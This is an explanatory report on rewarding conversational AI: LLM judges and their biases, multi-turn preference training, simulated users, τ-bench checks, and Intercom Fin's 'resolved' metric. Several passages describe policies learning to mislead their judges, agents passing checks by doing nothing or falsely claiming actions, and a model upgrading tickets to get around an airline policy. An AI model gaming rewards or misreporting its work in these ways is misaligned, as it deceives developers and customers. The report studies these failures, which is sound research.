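StepFun, a Chinese company, had trained its earlier speech models with rewards based on what a program could check, such as whether an answer was correct, and their conversation had become terse and flat. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the addition of a *generative reward model*, a language model that produces a judgment instead of only a number. This judge reads the whole dialogue, compares a reply from the model being trained with a reference reply, and grades it on a scale with several levels. StepFun then converts the grade into a reward. If the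 dialogue contains explicit requirements, such as a format or an instruction from an earlier turn, the judge also receives a rubric. Otherwise it compares the two replies without one.

StepFun trains on both kinds of judgment together because training on one after the other made the policy lose part of what it had learned. On a benchmark of multi-turn spoken dialogue, the new model scored 41.2 and its predecessor scored 24.6. StepFun also changed other stages of training, so the reward may account for only part of the gain.

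The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model whose main reward comes from preference comparisons. Rubric scores supplement these where consistency matters most, such as staying faithful to what the user said earlier. StepFun still used human preferences to train the R1.5 judge. It also had human listeners evaluate its synthetic speech, because language-model judges still struggle with intonation and complex emotion.

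### Agreement and correctness

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early figure for a judge's reliability in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85 per cent of the time, and they agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. Both figures leave out ties, including every pair on which GPT-4's choice changed when the answers swapped places. That removed about a third of the votes from the comparison between GPT-4 and people. With ties counted as a third option, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent.

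The earlier formula implies that raters who agree 81 per cent of the time are each right about 89 per cent of the time. A flawless judge would therefore match a single rater on only about 89 per cent of pairs, which makes it hard to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one by this measure.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show how little it tells them apart. They tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, on the MT-Bench votes and on JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct choice. All 21 agreed with the MT-Bench raters between 79 and 85 per cent of the time, but their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 65 to 96 per cent:

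| Judge | Agreement with raters (MT-Bench) | Correct choices (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

These judges look interchangeable if you compare only the middle column. The best of them are very accurate when an answer is either right or wrong, and they have improved quickly. When *JudgeBench* (2024) appeared, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 57 per cent, little better than guessing. The comparison over time is rough because the prompts differed.

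Norman and colleagues stress Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and was only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. The correction explains only part of the drop from the percentages, because 85 per cent agreement between two equally common options corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out.

Selecting or training a judge for agreement with human raters can even favour a judge that is wrong more often. In the earlier example, raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60 per cent of the time. On such pairs, a judge that always chooses the confident answer agrees with a rater 60 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses the correct answer agrees only 40 per cent of the time.

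Language models also have difficulty checking rubric items. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in frontier models' verdicts on detailed criteria for research reports and coding tasks. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts helped, with diminishing returns.

### Position, length and self-preference

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human feedback is often described as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. "Low-bias" is too generous to people, who tend to prefer confident and agreeable answers. The warning about bias in AI feedback is fair, since one model may label an entire dataset and repeat the same mistake throughout.

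*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favor the answer shown first, or the one shown second. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65 per cent of pairs and an early Claude model on 24 per cent. Newer judges also have this bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on picking the better of two summaries. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 per cent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

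A judge may pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 came within about four percentage points of choosing each position equally often on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, swapping the order changed the same model's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one.

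Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, yet favored one position about 69 per cent of the time. The usual correction is to run both orders and average the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, or count a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the average is 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference between the answers. The correction doubles the number of judgments needed, and if the judge's choice changes with the order on half the pairs, those pairs have no usable label.

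A preference for length is more dangerous in training than position bias. A developer can turn position bias into random noise by shuffling the order of the answers, but shuffling doesn't remove a preference for length, so the policy can learn to write more. Zheng and colleagues tested for this preference by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude rated the padded version higher in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4.

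By 2026, the correlation between extra length and a judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. The study used one prompt and ordinary answers, so it doesn't show how these judges would score answers from a policy being trained to score higher.

To control for length, an analyst can model the probability that the judge picks an answer as σ(q + c × extra length), where q is the difference in quality, and then set the extra length to zero. If q is 0.2 and the length term is 0.6, the longer answer wins 69 per cent of the time before the correction and 55 per cent after it. The method can overcorrect, because some answers need the extra length.

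*Self-preference* is harder to measure, since a model may favor its own answers because they are better. To address this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. They compared how often a judge passed failed answers of its own with how often it passed failed answers from unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own programs, though such errors were rare, since its verdicts were 97 per cent accurate overall. Some may also have occurred because the model misread a problem while writing the program and misread it again while judging.

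On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of five judges, which the team used as the reference. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with those of others, so the bias isn't universal. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which reports another medical test, found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Written criteria had little influence on the rankings, as the judges chose the same answer with and without them in 91.5 per cent of pairs.

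A judge that prefers its own writing may give higher scores to the answers that resemble it, and training would then make those answers more common. If the judge gave every answer from a policy the same bonus, the bonus would cancel when training compared those answers with one another. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different companies reduces self-preference but does not remove it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses such a panel during training and makes the judges' disagreement part of the reward.

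A wrong answer can also mislead a language model that is able to solve the problem itself. GPT-4 could solve certain simple mathematics problems, but when Zheng and colleagues showed it other models' solutions to them, it accepted an incorrect one in 14 of 20 trials. It failed 6 times when told to solve the problem first, sometimes because it copied a mistake from the solutions it was shown. It failed 3 times when the team had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference answer.

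### Training against a judge

These tests use answers that nobody has optimised for the judge's score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy is trained against a judge. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they treated a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. After training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers.

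Training against judges that scored at once, without reasoning first, led to the usual over-optimisation, and giving those judges rubrics did not solve the problem. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored very high with the gold-standard judge, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to mislead that judge as well.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. One policy with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models. A second judge is therefore a weak check on the first if both overrate the same kind of answer, and a developer still needs people to read what the policy writes.

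### What a judge can check

A judge has a large advantage over a user because the developer can show it information the user never sees. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that it has cancelled her subscription, but the billing system returned an error. She may leave the chat satisfied, but a judge with access to the system's log can mark the conversation as a failure. The judge can also check the reply against company rules she has never read. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), judges use tools to gather evidence for their verdicts.

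The value of such checking depends on the judge. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time about whether a program met a specific requirement. Few users could match that accuracy by reading the code. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, was right 46 per cent of the time.

Logs and rubrics don't contain what happened after the user left, so the judge's helpfulness score is a prediction based on what usually helps people who write similar messages. For example, the judge can recognize that restarting the router is a sensible first step when a connection drops, but only the user finds out whether the connection came back.

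## One verdict per conversation in simulated and task-based dialogue

The most direct way to find out whether a conversation helped someone is to ask her when it ends. Researchers trained telephone dialogue systems on such answers years before RLHF reached chat models. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained one that recommended restaurants in Cambridge, England. Each conversation earned

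reward = 20 × success − number of turns

where success is 1 or 0. A success in five turns earned 15, and a failure after twelve turns earned −12.

### Asking the user only when unsure

Su and colleagues paid people to talk to the system and told them what to find out. One caller was told to get the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant, but asked only for the number, got it, and reported success. An earlier method trained only on conversations in which the caller's report matched a check against the task, so the team needed about 700 conversations to get 500 it could use. The check is also impossible with real callers, because nobody knows in advance what they want.

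The team therefore trained a predictor of success alongside the dialogue policy. A neural network condensed each conversation into 64 numbers, and a Gaussian process turned those numbers into a probability of success, allowing for some mistaken reports. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After a warm-up period, the system asked the caller only when the probability of success lay between 15 and 85 per cent, and otherwise trained on the prediction.

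Over three runs totalling 2,550 conversations, the system asked callers for a verdict 454 times. In the later part of training, callers reported success in 90.9 per cent of its conversations, compared with 87.1 per cent for a system that asked every time and treated every answer as correct. Both figures are callers' own reports, so they don't show how many callers found everything they had been told to find.

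The predictor also counted too many conversations as successes. Callers considered 204 of the conversations in which the system didn't ask to be failures, and the predictor recognized only 52 per cent of these. The other failures earned the full 20 points. Asking only when unsure saves a great deal of labeling, but it can't correct the predictor's confident mistakes.

### Comparing complete conversations

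A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how well a conversation went. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, trained on comparisons between complete conversations instead. They argue that a rater often can't judge a single turn on its own. An assistant should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks a necessary detail, it should ask for it. The rater can't tell how useful that request was until she sees the user's reply and what the assistant does next.

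In one simulated setup, the policy talks to a second language model that plays the other party. The developer runs the conversation twice from the same starting point, and a judge picks the better of the two. The developer can pair every conversation this way because a simulated customer, unlike a real one, can have the same conversation again.

Multi-turn RLHF uses these comparisons to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores complete conversations. The team's own method, *multi-turn preference optimisation* (MTPO), instead trains a model that reads two conversations and predicts the probability that the judge prefers the first. This model can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can do. MTPO then has a policy compete against itself to approach a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

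The judge gives its verdict only at the end, so MTPO needs a way to share it out among the turns. It uses a *value function*, which estimates how a conversation is likely to end from the part that has already happened. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two quantities are

Q(x, y) = the probability that a conversation that has reached x and continues with reply y will beat a conversation by the current policy
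V(x) = the average of Q(x, y) over the replies the policy might give at x

The credit for a reply, called its *advantage*, is Q(x, y) − V(x). A positive advantage means the reply improved the conversation's prospects, and training makes that reply more likely. The rival conversation starts from the beginning, not from x, so if the policy's earlier replies have led to a hopeless position, even the best reply there has a low Q. This teaches the policy to avoid such positions.

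Shani and colleagues proved that MTPO converges to the equilibrium when it can compute Q exactly. In practice, a second neural network estimates V as a single number from the conversation up to a given turn, and it learns from how the conversations ended. The practical version also drops a term that the proof relies on for stability.

### A conversation that fails because of turn two

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, and her account shows five recent orders. In five out of seven conversations, the assistant asks which order she means, and 90 per cent of those conversations succeed. In the other two, it opens one of the orders at random, and 20 per cent succeed. The overall success rate is 70 per cent (5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2).

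In the conversation below, the assistant guesses wrong in turn two. It handles the rest competently but ends up sending a courier for the wrong shoes. The last three columns show the credit each reply would receive.

| Turn | What the assistant does | Rater who sees one turn at a time | Single label at the end | Learned value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets her and finds her account | Good | −0.70 | 0 |
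| 2 | Opens an order without asking which | Good | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| 3 | Asks what size she needs | Good | −0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | Checks that the size is in stock | Good | −0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | Books a courier | Good | −0.70 | 0 |
| 6 | Confirms the exchange | Good | −0.70 | −0.20 |

The rater who sees one turn at a time approves of every turn. If she had to choose between the assistant guessing which order the user meant and asking, she might well prefer the guess, because it moves the task forward. Training on her ratings would then teach the assistant to guess more often.

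The failed conversation is labelled 0, and subtracting the average success rate of 0.70 gives −0.70. Every turn receives this credit, so training discourages five competent replies as strongly as the guess. Over many conversations these errors cancel. A reply that makes no difference to the outcome receives +0.30 in the 70 per cent of conversations that succeed and −0.70 in the 30 per cent that fail, which averages zero. But the credits have a standard deviation of 0.46, so estimating the average for one such reply with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 conversations.

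The value function assigns most of the blame to turn two, where the chance of success fell from 0.70 to 0.20. If the assistant had asked instead of guessing, turn two would have received +0.20. Turn six gets the remaining −0.20 only because the result arrives then. When the guess is right, turn six gets +0.80. Guesses are right one time in five, so turn six's average credit after a guess is zero.

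This assumes the value function has learned the right probabilities. If it still put the chance of success after a guess at 0.70, turn six would get all the blame and turn two none.

### Teaching a student and selling a car

Shani and colleagues tested MTPO in two simulated settings. In Education Dialogue, which they created, the policy is a teacher and the simulated student has a preferred way of learning that the teacher has to discover. Google's Gemini Ultra model compared pairs of complete lessons. The team trained small T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and Gemini Ultra then judged the results:

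| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO preferred to the starting model | 91.4% | 95.9% |

The MTPO figures are for its stronger variant, which blends the policy with its starting model when generating conversations. The team also gave the single-turn method more information by continuing the conversation from each of two replies and judging the completed versions. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59.2 per cent of comparisons with that method, according to a smaller judge. One likely reason is that the resulting labels reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation, so they go out of date as the policy changes.

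Gemini Ultra supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the results show that MTPO produces conversations Gemini Ultra rates highly, not that anyone would learn more from them. The judge's prompt even called for qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity and encouragement. A verdict on a whole conversation can therefore be a preference rating rather than an outcome label.

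In the Car Dealer setting, the policy sells a car to a simulated customer, and the reward is the sale price, which a language model extracts from the conversation. To test whether comparisons lose information, the team trained MTPO only on preferences computed from the difference in price between two conversations. MTPO reached an average of 57.1, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4, a small gap but larger than the margins of error. With a fixed set of comparisons as training data, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Comparisons can therefore replace a numerical outcome with little loss in performance, at least when they follow that outcome as closely as these did.

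### Checking what changed in the database

In both settings, a language model read the conversation to decide how it had gone. If the task is to change something, a program can check whether it changed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test of this kind at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. A simulated customer talks to an agent that can look up and alter records in a shop's or an airline's database. The reward is

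r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it records the return of the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64. The rest of its wording doesn't matter. The restaurant caller who forgot to ask for the address would have failed a check like this, however satisfied she was.

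Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) extends the approach to banking and grades agents on whether they made the right updates, not on how convincing they sound. *τ²-Bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), lets both the agent and the simulated user act on a shared system, as when an agent talks a customer through a repair. Developers can also train agents on such tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) includes a simulated user in the reinforcement learning loop for a tool-using agent.

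Pleasant wording is unlikely to affect a database check, but the check can still pass bad conversations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent may pass even if it breaks company policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. Some tasks require no change to the database, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. A model trained on those airline tasks could earn a good deal of reward by learning to do nothing.

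In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked conversations that had passed for violations, such as invented prices or false claims that the agent had taken an action. They found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of passes, depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 did most of the checking, so the exact shares depend on its judgment.

The check can also fail good conversations. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes tasks in which airline policy forbade changes to basic economy tickets. The model sometimes upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flight, or cancelled the booking and made a new one. The customer got what she wanted, but only a refusal matched the answer key. It is debatable whether the model deserved to pass, since it followed the wording of the policy but defeated its apparent purpose.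 Correcting these and other tasks raised its airline score from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the database check with users' own reports. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and then said whether the agent, GPT-5.2, had succeeded. The agent passed the database check in 63.6 per cent of conversations. People called 70.6 per cent of the failed conversations successful, and they called 33 per cent of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. By these figures, people counted about 68 per cent of all conversations as successes, which is close to the pass rate, but their verdict differed from the database check in nearly half of the conversations. They were no more likely to report success when the agent had passed the check than when it had failed.

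This disagreement comes partly from customers who couldn't see the database, partly from errors in the original tasks, and partly from correct refusals, which pass the check but don't give the customer what she wanted. Because the two labels measure different things, a company that rewards "resolved" conversations has to decide which one it means by "resolved".

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

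MTPO learns to predict how a conversation will end. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate it by simulation. For each candidate reply, they have a language model play the user for the next few turns, score the resulting conversation, and average the scores over several continuations. The score is

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

where tokens measures how much the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and a model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

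In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives her code that also removes common words, which she didn't ask for. The other reply asks what she needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, since one program was wrong and the other reply contained no program. In simulation, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program within a few turns.

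The best versions, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, made modest absolute gains over a model that had only been told to ask questions. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0 to 14.0 per cent, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner.

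Training also made the model ask more questions than necessary. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulation can assign credit correctly only if the simulated user reacts as a person would. Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with people and with 31 simulators, and the agent succeeded more often with most of the simulators. Its success rate was 63.6 per cent with people and as much as 77.8 per cent with a simulator. The simulated customers were more polite than real people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

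*UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful runs the simulated user had broken its instructions, for example by giving a phone number before the agent asked for it. An agent trained with such a user has little incentive to learn to ask for the information it needs. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchases and found that the simulation's errors were concentrated among people who did not buy. If the customers in Car Dealer have the same fault, a policy could learn to insist on prices that would make real buyers leave.

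A lower success rate for the assistant doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that user models trained on real conversations make assistants look substantially worse because they expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But in tests by Zhou and colleagues, one such model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They attribute the low success rates with specialized user models to poor role-playing rather than realism.

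In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how well the finished assistant does with people, which is what matters most for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in the same way except for the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user. The other was the same model after fine-tuning on messages real people sent to chatbots. Two model judges were given the user's goal and gave each complete conversation a score, which was used as the reward.

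Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people wrote documents with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1 per cent of the time. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the two trained assistants widened in later turns.

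Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator helped, but using a larger model to role-play the user produced no clear improvement. Giving the role-playing model a personality trait, such as impatience, helped somewhat. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a user.

CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and people preferred the resulting assistant, so such simulators can be useful. The two projects used different assistants and rewards, and neither comparison shows which difference mattered. But the experiment by Suh and colleagues shows that a gain of 20 points with a simulated user can correspond to no gain with real users, even when the policy has not learned to manipulate the simulator. Their better simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, but people may respond differently to an assistant that training has changed.

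## Customer service: rewarding "resolved" conversations

A company that answers millions of customers' questions has real conversations to use and doesn't have to simulate them. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, was resolving almost two million issues a week in March 2026, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026). Fin answers from the help articles and policies of the business that uses it, and passes some conversations to human staff. Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce plans to buy it for $3.6 billion (Hale, 2026, *Salesforce snaps up customer service software giant Fin for $3.6bn*). The company charges businesses for each resolved conversation, so it has had to explain publicly what "resolved" means, which makes Fin the fullest public example of an outcome label in customer service.

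### What counts as resolved

Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines two kinds of resolution. Both depend on what the customer does after Fin's last answer. In a *confirmed resolution*, she replies that the answer was satisfactory, with something like "Ok thanks". In an *assumed resolution*, she leaves without asking for more help. Sher also explains how the rules apply to less obvious cases:

| What happens | Label |
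|---|---|
| The customer is frustrated with the answer and simply leaves | Resolved |
| She asks for a person, then goes quiet when Fin asks for details | Resolved |
| A member of staff steps in, though she hasn't asked for more help | Resolved |
| Fin detects her frustration and hands her to a person | Not resolved |
| She leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | Not resolved |
| She returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution cancelled |

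The second case happens only if the business has set Fin to collect details before a handover. A cancellation applies even if the customer returns in a later billing period.

The label is stricter than *deflection*, which also includes customers who left before getting an answer. Under Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, a customer who says the answer didn't help and then leaves counts as deflected but not resolved. If the customer gets the same bad answer and closes the window without typing anything, the conversation counts as resolved. In its marketing, Intercom says Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions", which is hard to reconcile with that rule.

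The rule about clarifying questions is fair for billing, because Fin hasn't answered anything yet. Used as a reward, it could train a policy to guess instead of asking. Some customers leave after the first reply, whatever it is, and their conversations count as resolved if that reply was a guess but not if it was a question.

Intercom charges the business $0.99 per resolution, at most once per conversation, so its revenue depends on the label. In March 2026 it began charging the same amount when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to a human. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that charging for results ties the company's revenue to Fin's performance. That holds as long as the label is right, but when a customer gives up silently, the business pays for a failed conversation and may never find out.

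*Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum (bosbeest, 2025), describes one business's check of its own conversations. Over four weeks Fin handled 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved, but the user read those 16 and found that Fin hadn't solved 9 of them. By these counts its true resolution rate was 17.5 per cent, not 40 per cent (the post gives 12.5 per cent, apparently by mistake). Sixteen conversations from one dissatisfied business tell us little about the typical error rate, but they show that the assumption can fail often.

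Intercom had told businesses at an event that a reply from their staff would cancel the resolution. In the same thread, its employees said that this was a mistake and that only a request from the customer cancels it. In another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a user says that Fin assumes a resolution after the customer has been silent for 24 hours, even if staff reply during that time.

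### How a model reads the customer's reply

Fin often asks customers whether its answer helped, and a model has to interpret their replies. This is easier than detecting approval in open-ended chat, where nobody has asked the user whether the answer helped. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes two models for interpreting these replies.

The first was a large language model prompted with instructions. It labelled the feedback in each customer reply as positive, negative or absent, and also labelled whether the customer had a further question and whether she had ended the conversation. For example, "yes, but my email address is wrong too" is positive feedback with a further question.

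The second is ModernBERT, a text classifier with 395 million parameters that is faster and cheaper to run. Intercom trained it on 900,000 English-language interactions, using the large model's decisions as the correct answers. Its input is only Fin's last turn and the customer's reply. On 99,000 other interactions, it gave the same feedback label as the large model 96.5 per cent of the time. That figure measures how well ModernBERT copies the large model, so any mistakes they share would count as agreement.

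To estimate how often the labels were wrong, Intercom had a third model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reason through 5,000 of the test interactions and label them independently. Sonnet agreed with 86 per cent of the large model's positive labels and 77 per cent of its negative ones. The large model also missed 23 per cent of the replies that Sonnet labelled negative. ModernBERT's precision on both kinds of feedback was within a percentage point of the large model's. Sonnet makes mistakes too, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that about one in seven replies labelled positive was not actually positive.

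Some of these errors favour Fin. In one conversation, Fin explained that only a person could unlock the customer's card, offered to find someone, and asked if that was what she was looking for. She wrote "Yes please", and the large model labelled her reply as positive feedback. A policy rewarded for such labels could learn to end its answers with offers that customers are likely to accept.

ModernBERT labelled this reply correctly, even though it was trained on the large model's labels. Training on many noisy labels can average out some of the errors, as it did for Anthropic's reward model.

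The classifier can also inflate the resolution rate by missing a complaint. If it finds no feedback in a message saying that the answer didn't help, and the customer then leaves, the conversation looks like an assumed resolution. If it makes the opposite error, Fin may keep working on a problem it has already solved.

The comparison with Sonnet covers only customers who wrote something. No classifier can determine from an empty reply whether the customer got what she needed.

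### Training on resolutions

Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, described the company's reinforcement learning on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026. His team built a *resolution model*, which estimates whether an answer has resolved the customer's question, to use in place of feedback from real customers. The reward combines this model's score with measures of style, such as answer length and the number of bullet points, and evaluations by language-model judges.

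The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Fin research group also names on its own page. GRPO samples several answers to the same message and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A real customer sees only one of these answers, but the resolution model can score them all. Because it scores single answers rather than whole conversations, there is less need to work out which turn earned the reward. As with any reward model, though, a policy can learn to write answers that the resolution model scores too highly.

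The team used live resolutions to train the model that searches for relevant help articles, but Reid said it didn't use them directly as a reward for its language models. When a customer confirms that an answer helped, the search model learns to match similar questions with articles like the one Fin used. The team also trained a second model to rank the articles found, and this model outperformed the commercial product it replaced. Fin's resolution rate rose from about 30 per cent at launch to nearly 70 per cent, and Reid attributed most of the rise to the systems around the main language model. So outcome labels may have helped Fin at least as much by improving its article search as by improving its writing.

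In March 2026, Intercom announced Apex 1.0, its own model for writing Fin's answers. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the company had further trained an open-weight model on its customer-service data, using reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. The company reports that Apex resolved 73.1 per cent of conversations, compared with 71.1 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 69.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At one large gaming business, the resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 per cent after the switch to Apex.

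These rates don't separate confirmed from assumed resolutions, so we can't tell from them alone whether Apex solved more problems or more customers gave up without saying so. Apex also produced 65 per cent fewer hallucinations (invented information) than Sonnet 4.6, which makes real improvement the more likely explanation.

Intercom has not disclosed how it weights the parts of the reward, what its judges look for, or which model it started from. It confirmed only that Apex has hundreds of billions of parameters. Reid spoke a month before the announcement, so the reward for Apex may differ from the one he described. The most important missing detail is whether the resolution model learned only from confirmed resolutions or also from assumed ones, in which case it would partly be predicting which answers make customers leave the conversation.

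Reid acknowledged this danger, saying that Intercom had to avoid building a "deflection machine". Before releasing a model, his team tests it on some live conversations and compares the results with the current model's. The new model should produce more assumed resolutions and must not produce fewer confirmed ones, and the ratio between the two should stay roughly constant.

By Apex 2.0, the company was using confirmed resolutions as its main measure. Fin reports 8.6 per cent more of them than with Apex 1.0, and 16.5 per cent fewer hallucinations. The first figure is a relative increase, so if 20 per cent of conversations had ended in a confirmation before, 21.7 per cent would now. A rise in confirmed resolutions is better evidence than a rise in all resolutions, because a policy can't increase confirmations by making customers leave in silence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of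 the reward, since Apex 2.0 also had a stronger base model and new training data.

### A higher score for solving fewer problems

Suppose a company tests two policies on 1,000 conversations each. Policy A solves more problems, but policy B leaves more of its failures unreported:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 600 | 560 |
| Problem unsolved, customer leaves silently | 100 | 180 |
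| Problem unsolved, customer complains or asks for a person | 300 | 260 |
| **Counted as resolved** | **700 (70%)** | **740 (74%)** |
| **Confirmed, if a third of solved customers say so** | **200** | **187** |

B helps 40 fewer people but has the higher resolution rate, because it has 80 more silent failures and those are also labeled "resolved". A developer who rewarded "resolved" conversations would train the policy to be more like B. At $0.99 per "resolved" conversation, B would also bring in $732.60 instead of $693, including $178.20 for conversations in which it solved nothing.

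B might give answers that sound so complete that customers leave to try them and discover the problem later, or it might tell customers less often that they can talk to a person. Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing, and here a convincing wrong answer would count as a success.

If the company counts only confirmed resolutions, A does better than B, 200 to 187. Reid's test would also flag B, because assumed resolutions rise from 500 under A to 553 under B while confirmed resolutions fall.

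However, the company would need about 14,000 conversations with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in confirmations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need only about 2,000 with each to detect the rise in the overall resolution rate. A small trial could therefore produce convincing evidence for B and no clear evidence against it. Fin handles more than enough conversations for the larger test, but a business with 40 conversations a month could never run it alone.

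### What makes a customer say thanks

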